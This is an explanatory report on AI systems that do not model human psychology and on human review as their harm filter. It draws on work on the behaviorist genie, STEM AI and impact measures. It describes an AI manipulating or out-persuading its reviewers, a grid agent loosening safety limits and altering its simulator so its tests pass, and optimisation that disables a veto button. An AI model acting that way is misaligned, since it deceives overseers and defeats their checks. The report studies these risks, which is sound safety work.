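# Human review as the harm filter for AI systems that do not model people

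## What a human-blind AI system is

A human-blind AI system has no model of human psychology, or only a very crude one. Such a system might be very good at designing molecules, circuits or mathematical proofs while having no representation of what a person would believe, notice or object to. The idea interested AI safety researchers mainly because a system that does not understand people is poorly equipped to deceive them. But a system that does not know what hurts people also cannot check its own designs for harm. Someone else has to check them, and the obvious candidate is a human who reviews each design before anyone uses it, so the approach depends on whether people can recognize harmful designs.

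In this report, a *human model* is a system's internal representation of how people think, react or judge, whether the system learned it from data or its designers built it in. The *harm filter* is the step that stops harmful outputs before anyone uses them. A *reviewer* is a person who judges an output's effects on people and decides whether it may be used. An output may be a plan of action or an *artifact*, which is something the system designs, such as a molecule or a program.

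A human model, as defined here, represents people's minds, not their bodies. A drug-design program may contain extensive data about which compounds kill liver cells and still have no human model, because it can predict cell death without representing anyone who would object to it.

### Why anyone would want blindness

To deceive a person, a system has to predict what that person will check, which mistake they will overlook, and how they will respond if the system behaves differently. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argued that a good psychological model makes deception much easier, along with hiding activity and finding holes in supposedly secure systems. They wrote, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space."

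"Design space" here means the range of possible systems, with similar designs close together. Suppose a system can predict how an engineer will react to each of a hundred possible messages. It can use those predictions to inform her, by picking the message that leaves her with the most accurate beliefs, or to manipulate her, by picking the message that gets her to press the button. Only the selection rule differs, so a small error in the code or the training could turn an informing system into a manipulative one. A system that can't predict her reactions would have to change more to become manipulative.

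Kumar and Garrabrant made a related argument about ordinary bugs. In their toy example, a programmer gets a sign wrong, so a system minimises what it should maximise. A system meant to solve puzzles would then be bad at puzzles, but one whose objective was a detailed representation of human preferences would seek out what people least want and have the information to find it. They claimed only that, whatever the overall chance of a catastrophic bug, the worst outcomes depend on information about people, so a system without that information is less likely to reach them.

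The best recent evidence suggests that less of an AI system's power over people comes from psychological insight than one might think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments covering almost 19,000 conversations. AI systems shifted people's policy views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. When the researchers held the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. They traced the advantage to the quantity of information the AI could deploy, and they noted that misaligned systems might use persuasion on the people who audit them.

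This result complicates the case for human-blindness, because a fluent system with a shallow grasp of psychology might still persuade a reviewer by burying them in facts. The experiments involved general language models, so they cannot settle how persuasive a system that does not model people would be. But the result does suggest that a narrow output channel matters as well as a lack of psychological knowledge, since a program that returns only a list of atoms and bonds has little room to argue for them.

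### Where the idea comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out a detailed version of this idea in *Behaviorist genie*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that hosted much of his writing on AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "genie" to mean an advanced AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for a user. "Behaviorist" alludes to B. F. Skinner's behaviorist psychologists, who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads.

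A behaviorist genie is an AI that is not allowed to model any mind in more detail than an approved list of model types permits. The ban covers its programmers and other AI systems, and possibly the genie's own mind. On Arbital, Yudkowsky wrote that the ban might reduce the danger of the AI manipulating its programmers. It might also reduce the danger of "mindcrime", the possibility that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would itself be sentient and that the AI could then mistreat it. He also hoped the ban would make self-improvement harder and keep the AI from modelling distant hostile superintelligences. The AI would still be extremely good with material objects and technology, perhaps good enough to change the course of events.

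Enforcing the ban is the hard part, because the designers would need a reliable way to tell whenever the AI was modelling a human or anything humans have partly shaped, such as cities, markets and the contents of any library. Yudkowsky described two routes. A self-modifying AI could detect that a problem was turning into one about minds and divert it to the approved models. Or designers could build a system from known algorithms, give it no means of improving itself, and leave out most of the capacity for modelling people. Human monitors could then approve each new subject it took up, although he pointed out that this would work badly if the system proposed a new human-modelling domain every second and someone had to check them all.

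Yudkowsky acknowledged that most other safety problems would still need solving, and that the restriction would rule out obvious ways of getting an AI to learn what people value. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted in a comment that anyone would accept the loss of usefulness. Yudkowsky still kept the principle in a later list of design rules, which he was drafting for a fiction project, as he explained in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. The list, which a reader reposted as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, pairs "behaviorism" with "domaining", under which a system working out how to build a molecular tool should not be reasoning about its operators at the same time. Another rule, "operator-looping", gives vital thinking to the human operators wherever they can manage it.

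Kumar and Garrabrant, who worked at DeepMind and MIRI respectively, had in mind a research agenda more than a particular machine. They thought the field had neglected practical work on safe AI without human models. Many leading safety proposals include such models because they train systems on human feedback or have them infer human values. In Kumar and Garrabrant's view, what people approve of is only a proxy for what they want. A system that models approval can learn to gain it without doing what people want, which also makes approval weaker evidence that a design is good.

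They did not present the case as decisive. They wrote that if somebody builds a system that solves theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing, it is unclear how anyone would use it to bring about a better future, since the system gives no guidance on what to do with the results. People, or other systems without human models, would have to turn every useful goal into a precise task that does not refer to human preferences, and explicit task descriptions tend to leave out things people care about.

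In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) developed this idea into a training method called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract science, engineering and mathematics problems, and use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to confirm that it was not modeling anything outside those subjects. Hubinger hoped this would produce a powerful problem-solver that was far less able to deceive people.

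Hubinger thought STEM AI probably fails at *outer alignment*, which requires that people would like a system that fully pursued its training objective. The best possible solver of science problems would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid interference, regardless of what it knew about psychology. *Inner alignment* requires that training produce a system that pursues the intended objective. The sandbox helps with this but is not enough, because a model that reasons only about the sandbox could still create another model that reasons beyond it. Hubinger suggested either preventing the model from running any internal optimisation, or ensuring that such optimisation never considers its wider consequences. He expected either condition to be easier to enforce if the system does not model humans, since modelling an agent may push a system towards becoming one.

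Hubinger's other two criteria concern cost and usefulness. He left open how well machine learning would scale on scientific problems compared with language. He thought the system would be severely limited in what it could do, but that it might still lead to cures for major illnesses and larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. His most specific complaint was that STEM AI cannot help with alignment research, because its safety comes from not thinking about people, and aligning an AI with people requires thinking about them. It could therefore produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without making it any safer. Directing the system towards something like whole-brain emulation might help, though he was unsure that this would work.

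This last objection is about what happens after the system succeeds, and it applies no matter how little the system knows about people. A reviewer who looks only for direct injury would also miss the problem, since each artifact might be harmless on its own.

### Degrees of blindness

Kumar and Garrabrant treated human modelling as nearly a binary choice between doing it very well and avoiding it altogether. Their own discussion shows why avoiding it completely is difficult. A task such as designing a city's transit system is inherently about people, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever wrote it. In practice, systems model people to varying degrees, depending on what they learn from and what their users ask them to do.

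DeepMind's AlphaZero is almost entirely human-blind. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes how the program mastered chess through self-play, without human supervision. Its training included no human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that many human chess concepts can be read from its network, but these are concepts about chess, not people, and humans and the program reached them separately. Self-play would not teach the program that a human opponent gets tired or hates losing a queen.

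The training data of a protein-structure predictor such as DeepMind's AlphaFold reveal only slightly more about people. The system uses sequences and laboratory-measured structures to learn how chains of amino acids fold. People chose which proteins to measure, partly out of medical interest, so the data faintly reflect human priorities, but it would be very hard to extract a theory of human behaviour from them.

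Whether a molecule generator is human-blind depends more on the details. Its training data may consist of compounds that chemists thought worth making, and its scoring rule may reward properties that people want in a drug, but these contain very little information about human psychology. If the developers also train the generator on chemists' ratings of its candidates, training rewards it for learning what chemists like, including whatever makes a poor molecule look promising to them. The system then acquires a small human model, even though the chemistry is unchanged.

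Today's leading general language models are far from human-blind, because they learn from human text on an enormous scale. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) describes the pretraining data of language models as typically consisting of large collections of books, articles and blog posts. Training a model to predict what a person will write next rewards learning what people believe and want. Models also apply some of this knowledge to their users. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models infer attributes of their users from conversation and adapt their behaviour accordingly. The study tested only small open models, of seven to eight billion parameters, but there is no obvious reason to expect larger models to do this less.

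Filtering people out of the training data would leave very little to train a human-blind system on, because human thought and behaviour run through almost everything people write. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, but warns of high costs, filtering errors and damage to the quality of the dataset. Those successes involve fairly narrow subjects. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) filtered out discussion of AI, a single topic, with a blocklist that flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data.

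Filtering also stops when training ends. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the general point that a model without some dangerous capability may still acquire it through external tools such as online retrieval. A human-blind system with a web browser might therefore not remain human-blind for long. Combining systems raises the same problem. If a general language model chooses the targets for a molecule generator and writes up its results, the reviewer is dealing with a system that models people, even if the generator itself does not.

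For now, the design fits narrow scientific systems best. A general system of the kind Hubinger had in mind, with broad scientific ability and no models of people, would need different training data from that used for today's leading models.

### Two ways to hurt people

An AI system can hurt people by using what it knows about them. In the transit example, a system that models the city council could hide a weak design behind the arguments its members find most convincing. It could also learn which figures they never check.

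A system can do just as much damage because its model leaves too much out. Asked to minimise journey times, a human-blind system might run freight trains past a hospital all night because its model of the city does not count lost sleep as a harm. This involves no deception, so a lie detector would find nothing. The wish-granting device in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which drops a burning beam on its user, fails people in much the same way.

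Blindness addresses the manipulation but does not prevent the freight trains. It may well make them more likely, because a system with a decent model of people could at least predict that the patients would complain. Designers can write specific prohibitions into the task, such as a limit on noise at night, but only for harms they have already thought of. Everything else reaches the reviewer, who has to supply the knowledge of people that the designers deliberately left out of the system.

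## How the work is divided between the system and its reviewers

People have to tell a human-blind system what to look for before it can produce anything. In *Safe plan identification and verification*, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI that takes orders must recognise outcomes in which the task is done, produce a plan that reaches one of them without bad side effects, and let the user confirm through further questions that the plan is acceptable. A human-blind system can produce the plan, but people have to judge which side effects are bad.

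### From a need to a decision

Suppose a city wants its residents to spend less time travelling. That goal is about people, so planners have to restate it as a task that doesn't mention them. They give the system a map, a budget, a table of how many trips run between each pair of districts, and an instruction to minimise the average journey time. The table records where people travel now, but a new transit line will change where they choose to live and work, and forecasting those choices takes a model of human behaviour. The planners must therefore make the forecast themselves and enter it as fixed numbers. If the forecast is wrong, the system cannot detect the error.

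The system then searches for routes and timetables that score well. The search requires an accurate model of the physical world, including how quickly trains brake and how far their noise carries. The city uses the system because it does this better than human planners. But when two timetables score equally, the system has no grounds for choosing the one residents would find easier to live with, unless the planners have expressed the difference in physical terms.

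The system returns the best plan with a list of its predicted physical effects. The list might include noise of 70 decibels at the east wall of a certain building between one and four in the morning. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) distinguished observing an effect from recognising it as a harm. A robot may detect the scratch it has left on a wall without having any information that scratches are unwelcome. Similarly, the system can predict the noise without having any information that it is unwelcome.

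The reviewer has to work out from the figure how the noise affects people. She needs to know that the building is a hospital, that the wards are on its east side, and that patients sleep badly with that much noise outside. Even if she is an expert in acoustics, she may need to ask a nurse where the wards are.

The reviewer can now release the plan, reject it or send it back. If she sends it back, the system can't use an objection like "too loud for the patients", so she again has to put it in physical terms, perhaps as a limit of 40 decibels at that wall at night. People therefore have to translate in both directions in each round.

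How developers feed a reviewer's objection back into the system affects whether it starts to model people. Adding a decibel limit gives the system a fact about one wall, but training it on reviewers' verdicts starts to give it a human model, as training on chemists' ratings does for a molecule generator. Kumar and Garrabrant noted that even without such training, repeatedly rejecting outputs and debugging the system favours versions that fool the reviewers, though they thought this pressure was weaker than when the system itself models people.

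Designers should also avoid scoring the system across several rounds together. Yudkowsky argued in *User manipulation* that an AI that follows instructions will by default forecast more success where the instructions are easier, which gives it an incentive to steer its users toward those instructions. Even a human-blind system, though badly equipped to steer anyone, could find by trial and error that vaguer lists of effects are followed by fewer new limits, without knowing any psychology.

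### Reporting large physical effects

Any plan has far more effects than a person could review. Arbital's *Low impact* explains that even twitching a thumb has an infinitesimal influence on everything that happens afterwards. The system therefore needs a rule for which effects to report, and the rule can't be "report whatever matters to people", because the system does not model people.

One candidate comes from research on *low-impact* AI, which aims to avoid disastrous side effects by avoiding large side effects in general. The designers choose a null action, meaning roughly that the system does nothing, and a measure of distance between possible outcomes. The impact of a plan π is then

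impact(π) = E[d(o_π, o_0)]

where o_π is the outcome if the system carries out the plan, o_0 is the outcome under the null action, d is the distance between them, and E is the average over the system's uncertainty.

Researchers first wanted to use this impact measure as a penalty, so that the system would choose plans with little impact. But an AI told to cure cancer with minimum impact might kill enough people to keep the annual death rate unchanged. If the designers exempt everything that follows from completing the task, they allow too much. An AI told to paint all cars pink could use self-replicating machines as paint, and the exemption would cover the replication as well as the owners' surprise. Distinguishing between those two consequences seems to require judging which changes are acceptable, which the impact measure was meant to avoid.

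Arbital suggests a more modest use of the measure, which is to alert the operators to every large effect, sorted by size, and let them decide which ones are acceptable. This suits a human-blind system because calculating the distances requires knowledge of physics but not of psychology.

Physical size is a poor guide to harm. A contributor to *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* asked in what sense terrible situations involve a higher objective impact than the intended ones. Ranking the transit plan's effects by size would put the two million tonnes of earth from a tunnel at the top and the noise at the hospital very near the bottom, because sound moves air by tiny amounts. A cut-off low enough to include the noise would also admit a huge number of harmless effects. Designers could choose a distance measure that gives extra weight to night-time noise, but this has the same limit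 as a written prohibition.

Using examples to train the system to flag dangerous effects has a different weakness. A commenter on *Low impact* worried that an AI might learn a peculiar version of the rule that works until the AI gains new options and then fails on an odd case.

A stricter approach is to make the system ask permission. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh argued that a safe agent should change only those features of its environment that the user has explicitly permitted it to change. They gave the example of a robot that must turn off a switch in a building with a carpet, boxes and doors. The robot starts with the best route that has no side effects, and may then ask whether certain side effects, such as moving a box, are allowed. It chooses its question by *minimax regret*, which means it picks the question that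 minimizes how far short of the best possible result it could fall, given the worst possible answer. In a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, they looked for a method that asks about as few side effects as possible before it either finds a safe plan or proves that there is none.

Minimax regret doesn't require an estimate of how likely the person is to say yes, so a system with no human model can use it. But it does require a list of features to ask about. Features such as "carpet" and "box" are easy to list for a building, but nobody has such a list for everything a new compound might do.

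Choosing questions well also means leaving some out. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents gather information from people, assigns no value to a question if the same plan is best whatever the answer. In one of its cases, a change in the price of glucose syrup lowers a manufacturer's profit but leaves the best blend of ingredients unchanged, so asking about the price couldn't have improved the decision. A harm filter should apply this test with care, because building nothing is always an option. If every good route crosses the same bridge, asking whether the bridge will make people ill doesn't help to choose between the routes, but the answer may well be a reason to reject them all.

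### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano

The clearest argument about this division of labour is in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a page about advanced AI systems that carry out limited orders. Behaviorist genies are one subtype of these systems. Yudkowsky defended an "online genie" that conservatively pursues short-term objectives that people give it. The genie describes its plans and their probable consequences, and people check them before it acts. They then look at the results before asking for anything else.

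He summarized the instruction as telling the genie to avoid needless effects and "tell me about the large effects you do expect so I can check". He accepted that such a genie would avoid some effects that nobody minded and raise some checks that nobody needed, but it wouldn't have to predict what its users consider harmful so well that checking became pointless. He thought it plausible, at better than even odds, that an AI with that ability would be much harder to build. His example was a conservative genie that could make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society.

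Christiano doubted that the genie's problem was easier. He didn't see how a system could follow an instruction like "do no harm" without predicting what its user would describe as a harm. He also thought consulting people on every medium- or long-term decision would quickly become impractical, and that the human effort would multiply as systems consulted other systems.

Christiano observed that in most thinking about AI control, people contribute goals and the machine contributes ability. In Yudkowsky's scheme, people also contribute an ability, because they are better than an early AI at reasoning about other people. This point applies especially to human-blind systems. The whole system is then part machine and part human, and Christiano concluded that a strictly superhuman AI would not need the human part.

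Yudkowsky agreed about early genies. His further reason for keeping people involved with later ones was that intelligence alone would not answer some questions of value. Two minds could reason flawlessly and still want different things, so an AI that is very good at well-specified problems might need people to point it in a direction they like.

Christiano's observation holds for a human-blind system however capable it becomes, because its designers withhold the missing ability on purpose. The design also means that people can contribute factual errors as well as unwise goals. A city's wish for shorter journeys may be unwise, but it involves no judgment about whether trains wake patients, whereas a reviewer has to make that judgment and can get it wrong. Because the reviewer's role is to detect harm, she has a miss rate, which is the share of harmful outputs that she approves.

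### The pseudo-genie

Christiano's main argument was that anyone who could build a safe genie could also remove most of the human involvement. He had described the mechanism in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. Whenever the system needs a human judgement, it flips a coin that comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%. On heads, it consults a person, who may take hours and may answer after the system has acted. Either way, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if consulted. At that rate, a million decisions would produce about ten consultations. These give the system something definite to predict and some data to learn from, and they keep the person in practice.

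A *pseudo-genie* is a genie with this mechanism in place of its human checks. On Arbital, Christiano made the weak claim that a pseudo-genie would not fail catastrophically unless it made an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would also have failed catastrophically. His strong claim was that, if the person behaves sensibly, the inaccurate prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong. He thought predictions good enough to avoid such errors were quite achievable, because predicting that a user won't give an order that gets him killed doesn't require a subtle understanding of human values. He thought smaller mistakes might be regrettable, but he didn't expect them to make the system pursue alien goals.

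Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weak claim, provided that "accurate" meant correct and not merely reasonable given the evidence so far. His example was ten barrels that a person can look into and the AI can't. Nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth contains white balls. The AI predicts "red", which is a sensible inference from its data but an absurd mistake to the person. He argued that people should stay in the loop precisely because new cases can make a reasonable prediction wrong.

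He was also worried about small errors that add up. If a person would raise an important objection in about one round out of a hundred, silence is the most likely response in any single round, so a system that always acts on the most likely response will never receive the objection. Real people with an independent 1% chance of objecting in each round have a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of staying silent through a hundred rounds, and less than a one in ten thousand chance of staying silent through a thousand.

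His most serious objection applies even when the AI predicts people's approval correctly. An AI that searches for proposals people will approve may find one that they would approve by mistake and that would kill them. Christiano could answer that this falls under his second condition, since a real person would have approved the same proposal from the original genie. He also said that a system should never optimise its plans to get past a classifier of what people find objectionable.

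But the original genie might never have found that proposal. If it had no model of the reviewer, its search couldn't aim at her mistakes, whereas the pseudo-genie contains a predictor of them. Yudkowsky allowed for this by agreeing only if the conversion introduced no new ways of optimising against the operator. For genies in general, the dispute depends on whether designers can keep the predictor's output from guiding the search. Yudkowsky has the stronger argument for human-blind systems, because adding the predictor restores the human modelling that the designers removed.

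### Why a blind system cannot take the shortcut

Anything that predicts human verdicts is by definition a human model, so no system can be both a pseudo-genie and human-blind. A human-blind system also couldn't learn to predict verdicts from a handful of consultations. Christiano explained on Arbital that a sophisticated AI could manage with very few because it would use everything else it had learned about people. If it had heard someone say "Please be careful with those boxes", it would predict an objection to any plan that involves dropping them. He thought a weaker system might have to consult its overseer regularly. A human-blind system has no background knowledge of people, so it is as weak as possible in this respect, even if it is skilled in chemistry.

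Designers might try a cruder substitute, such as a table of physical features that have led to rejection before. This would catch repeats but miss new kinds of harm, which are the ones for which people most need the filter. A separate checker that models people and examines outputs after the search has finished would at least keep its knowledge out of the search, but the combined system would then include a model of people.

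*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) offers a different way to consult people less. Its agent assumes the worst about what it doesn't know and hands control to a human mentor when the mentor could do much better. The probability of asking falls towards zero over time. The paper also proves, roughly, that if some kind of event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause it on its own. This guarantee is attractive for an agent doing familiar work but less useful for a system valued for inventing things. Judging when the mentor would do better also seems to require at least a crude model of the mentor.

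So an actual person has to judge any output whose effects on people are in doubt.

### What people can review

People can apply their judgement at four points, and they can see different harms at each. Suppose the city has also asked the system for a compound that stops train wheels squealing on tight curves.

| What people review | A harm they can catch | A harm they will usually miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
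| The task, before the search | The task sets no limit on noise at night | A harm peculiar to a solution nobody has seen yet |
| The plan, before anyone acts on it | Freight trains will pass the hospital at 3 a.m. | An effect missing from the list of predictions |
| The artifact, before use | The compound burns skin | A safe compound that maintenance crews apply in a dangerous way |
| The result, after use begins | Passengers get headaches from the smell | Damage that appears years later or far away |

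Reviewing the task is efficient because one correction improves everything the search then produces. It is also the only review that happens before the city has an attractive design.

Reviewers can test a system on invented cities to find recurring flaws in its plans before they affect real residents. Kumar and Garrabrant imagined running a transit-design system in a sandbox, first on invented data for an ordinary city and then on more outlandish data, and examining its proposals each time. However, this won't reveal a problem that arises only when a freight line runs beside a hospital unless one of the invented cities has a hospital there.

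Reviewers need to approve both an artifact and the plan that uses it, because approving one doesn't show that the other is safe. The compound might be harmless in the quantities a laboratory tests but pollute a river when rain washes it off every curve in the network. A reviewer can also find nothing wrong with the plan "apply compound to rails" while knowing nothing about the compound.

Some harms depend on circumstances that no earlier reviewer considered. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The problem emerged only once the product was in use in Asia. It was easy to understand, and a reviewer who knew that many people there sleep on the floor might have predicted it from a description of the machine.

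Reviewers can only assess results they hear about, and the people who get hurt aren't always the people who report. In another of Saisubramanian and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car speeds through a puddle and splashes pedestrians while getting its owner there on time. Similarly, a city that surveyed only its passengers would not hear from the hospital.

Review also depends on being able to stop the plan. Arbital describes *abortable plans*, which people can interrupt partway with little lasting effect. If the plan involves self-replicating machines, for example, each one has a way to switch it off. The city could get some of this protection by running the new timetable on existing track for a month before it digs the tunnel. It has fewer options with the compound, because whatever washes into the river during a trial stays there. A small trial on one curve limits the damage, but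 the reviewers still need to catch the worst harms before it starts.

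## Why a system blind to people produces harmful designs

How much reviewers have to catch depends on the *harm rate*, the share of a system's outputs that would hurt people if used. If a system returns a thousand designs at a harm rate of one in ten thousand, there is probably nothing to catch. At a rate of one in five, reviewers have to find about two hundred harmful designs.

Even if a system has no goal of hurting people, the harm it causes is unlikely to be limited to rare accidents. Hurting people often frees up something the system can use, such as space, money or time, and a system searching for the best score will tend to find those opportunities.

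### The Outcome Pump

The wish-granting device in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which Yudkowsky called the Outcome Pump, contains no information about what people value. It is a tiny time machine that resets the world until it gets a certain kind of outcome. The user sets a reset probability for each outcome. If the pump resets 99% of the time when a coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails, the odds of ending up with tails go from even to 99 to 1. In general,

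P(o) ∝ P₀(o) × (1 − R(o))

where P₀(o) is the ordinary probability of an outcome o, R(o) is its reset probability, and P(o) is its probability once the pump is running.

In the story, a fire has trapped the user's elderly mother, and the user can't go in after her because he or she is in a wheelchair. The pump doesn't accept English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and makes the reset probability fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body into the sky, far from the centre.

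The wish sounds safer than it is because nobody trying to rescue a person would consider blowing up the building. If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls out of a second-story window and breaks her neck. With each fix, the user writes down one more judgment, and Yudkowsky argued that the full list would be enormous. It would have to cover the mother's health, her state of mind, and even how much it matters if the family dog dies fetching help.

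In a 2024 note, Yudkowsky explained that the story is about how much information it takes to specify what people value, not about what an AI could predict or understand. An AI might understand that the mother wants to live and still pursue an objective that ignores this. A human-blind system has the same problem with its objective, and it also has no information that anyone would mind her death.

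The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, meant to give the user a veto. If the user presses it, the pump will almost certainly reset that future. In the story, the burning beam comes down before the user can reach the button.

Suppose the mother has just died and there are a thousand equally likely ways for events to continue. In 999 of them the user presses the button, and in the other one something stops the user first. If the pump lets through only one in a million of the futures with a press, the single future without one becomes about a thousand times likelier than all the others combined. The pump needs no model of the user's grief or reflexes to do this. It selects only on whether the button is physically pressed, so it doesn't distinguish between futures where the user is happy and futures where the user is dead.

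The button does some good because it also makes a real rescue more likely, after which the user would have no reason to press it. But it makes it more likely that the user will be disabled in the same way, and the distance rule still favours the explosion.

A veto after the event would be even weaker without a time machine, because pressing the button would not bring the mother back. Reviewers who judge a design before anyone uses it avoid this problem. They also avoid the problem with the beam, as long as developers don't reward the system for a lack of objections.

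### What happens to things the objective omits

The explosion is fiction, but the mistake behind it is ordinary. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, who named "omitting something from the objective that you do actually care about" as one of the most common patterns. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this omission does damage.

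In the model, a state of the world has L attributes that a person values, and the person's utility rises with each of them. A resource constraint limits which states are possible. Increasing any attribute uses some of the resource, so the attributes compete. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't fall. The designer gives a machine an objective that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one. The machine then changes the world step by step, and its score either reaches the highest value the constraint allows or grows without limit.

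Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if this process settles at a particular state, every attribute the objective omits is at its minimum. Suppose the objective omits pedestrian safety, and safety is still slightly above its minimum. The machine could raise its score by reducing safety a little more and using the freed resource for something the objective includes, so the process hasn't settled yet.

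A toy example shows the size of the loss. A city splits 100 units of resources between traffic speed s and pedestrian safety f, and the true value of a split is √s + √f. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of either good adds less value than the one before.

| Units for speed | Units for safety | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
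| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

If the city starts at the top row, a system that optimizes only speed moves it down the table. At first this makes the city better off. After the balanced split, each further unit of speed takes away more value in safety than it adds. The last unit adds 0.05 points for speed and removes a full point for safety, but a system scored on speed alone will still take it. That unit accounts for nearly a quarter of the loss relative to the best split, so stopping the search a little early makes a large difference.

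Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in an example about recommending online content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the objective includes only two of these. Whichever two they included, further optimization eventually left the designer worse off than at the start.

The first theorem doesn't imply a disaster, because an omitted attribute's minimum may be tolerable. If the attribute is the colour of the buses, nobody is hurt when it reaches its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can become arbitrarily large. Roughly, any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The toy city loses only about 30% of its best value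 because √f can't go below zero. If its value were log s + log f, the loss would grow without limit as safety approached zero.

They also studied two remedies. One is for the machine to hold every omitted attribute constant. A higher score then always means higher utility, but the machine has to protect things that nobody has listed. The other is for a person to keep revising the objective as the world changes, which works if the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly for the person to react.

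### The same failure in simulations

The theorems assume a machine that optimizes completely. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens under ordinary training. They wrote nine flawed objectives for four simulated settings: road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. They trained agents on these objectives, then scored the agents on the true ones. Five of the flawed objectives reduced the true score, and in four of those five, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once the model passed a certain size.

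In a traffic simulation used by Pan and colleagues, cars had to merge from a ramp onto a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the objective rewarded high average speed. Smaller models merged, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger models stopped their car on the ramp and let the more numerous highway cars go past at full speed. The controller received only the positions and speeds of cars, so it had no information about the passengers it stranded. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports the same behaviour in a later version of the simulation, where the car waits indefinitely and traps everyone behind it.

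In the epidemic case, the objective covered health and the economy but left out political consequences. The larger model imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But people would have faced strict rules before seeing much sign of an outbreak, which Pan and colleagues noted might cause unrest. This kind of harm depends on what people believe, so a system that does not model people is especially likely to miss it.

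The kind of flaw seemed to matter too. Objectives that measured the wrong thing, or the right thing in too few places, reduced the true score in four of five cases. Objectives that gave the right things the wrong weights did so in one of four. There were only nine cases, and the researchers chose the flaws, so five in nine is not an estimate of any real system's harm rate. The results do show that the problem can arise without a perfect optimizer.

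### A drug-design program

Designers can build some judgments of harm into the score of a system that does not model people. Drug-design programs, for example, commonly generate candidate molecules and use a separate scoring term to penalise those predicted to be toxic.

In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals described reversing that term to prepare a conference talk on misuse. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the program produced 40,000 candidates that it predicted to be highly toxic. The researchers said this took less than six hours, as quoted in Rosenzweig's *Artificial Intelligence and Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2022). They didn't make any of the molecules, so the toxicity is only a prediction.

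The generator's ability to design molecules did not include a preference for safe ones. The judgment of harm was in the scoring term.

### When the harm rate is low

A weak search is much less likely to find a harmful design than a strong one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates this with an AI agent that maintains the software for a power grid. If the agent acts at random, it probably won't get a code change accepted. If it is extremely capable and its score depends on the number of outages, it may loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, because those shutdowns cause most of the outages. It may also alter the simulator so that its code still passes the safety tests. Recorded outages then fall while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

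They also asked how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a very capable system can safely pursue it. In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, independently of the others, and

information ≥ (1/p) × D(v‖q)

Here p is the probability that an outcome is attainable, q is the probability that it is safe, and v is the required probability that the system ends up somewhere safe. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far v is from q. The factor 1/p appears because the objective has to identify many safe outcomes in case most are unattainable.

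The size of this bound depends heavily on the values assumed. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable, and v is one half, the bound is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which designers could write. But Marklund and colleagues suggested that for the grid agent, specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrative. The simplest case also assumes that learning whether one outcome is safe reveals nothing about any other, an assumption the researchers only partly relaxed. Even so, a human-blind system's objective contains so little information about what people want that it could fall short of a fairly modest bound.

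Their final theorem, however, shows that under mild conditions even an objective with very little information can do better than no optimization, if the designers limit how hard the system pursues it. The toy city likewise gains from the first forty units moved to speed.

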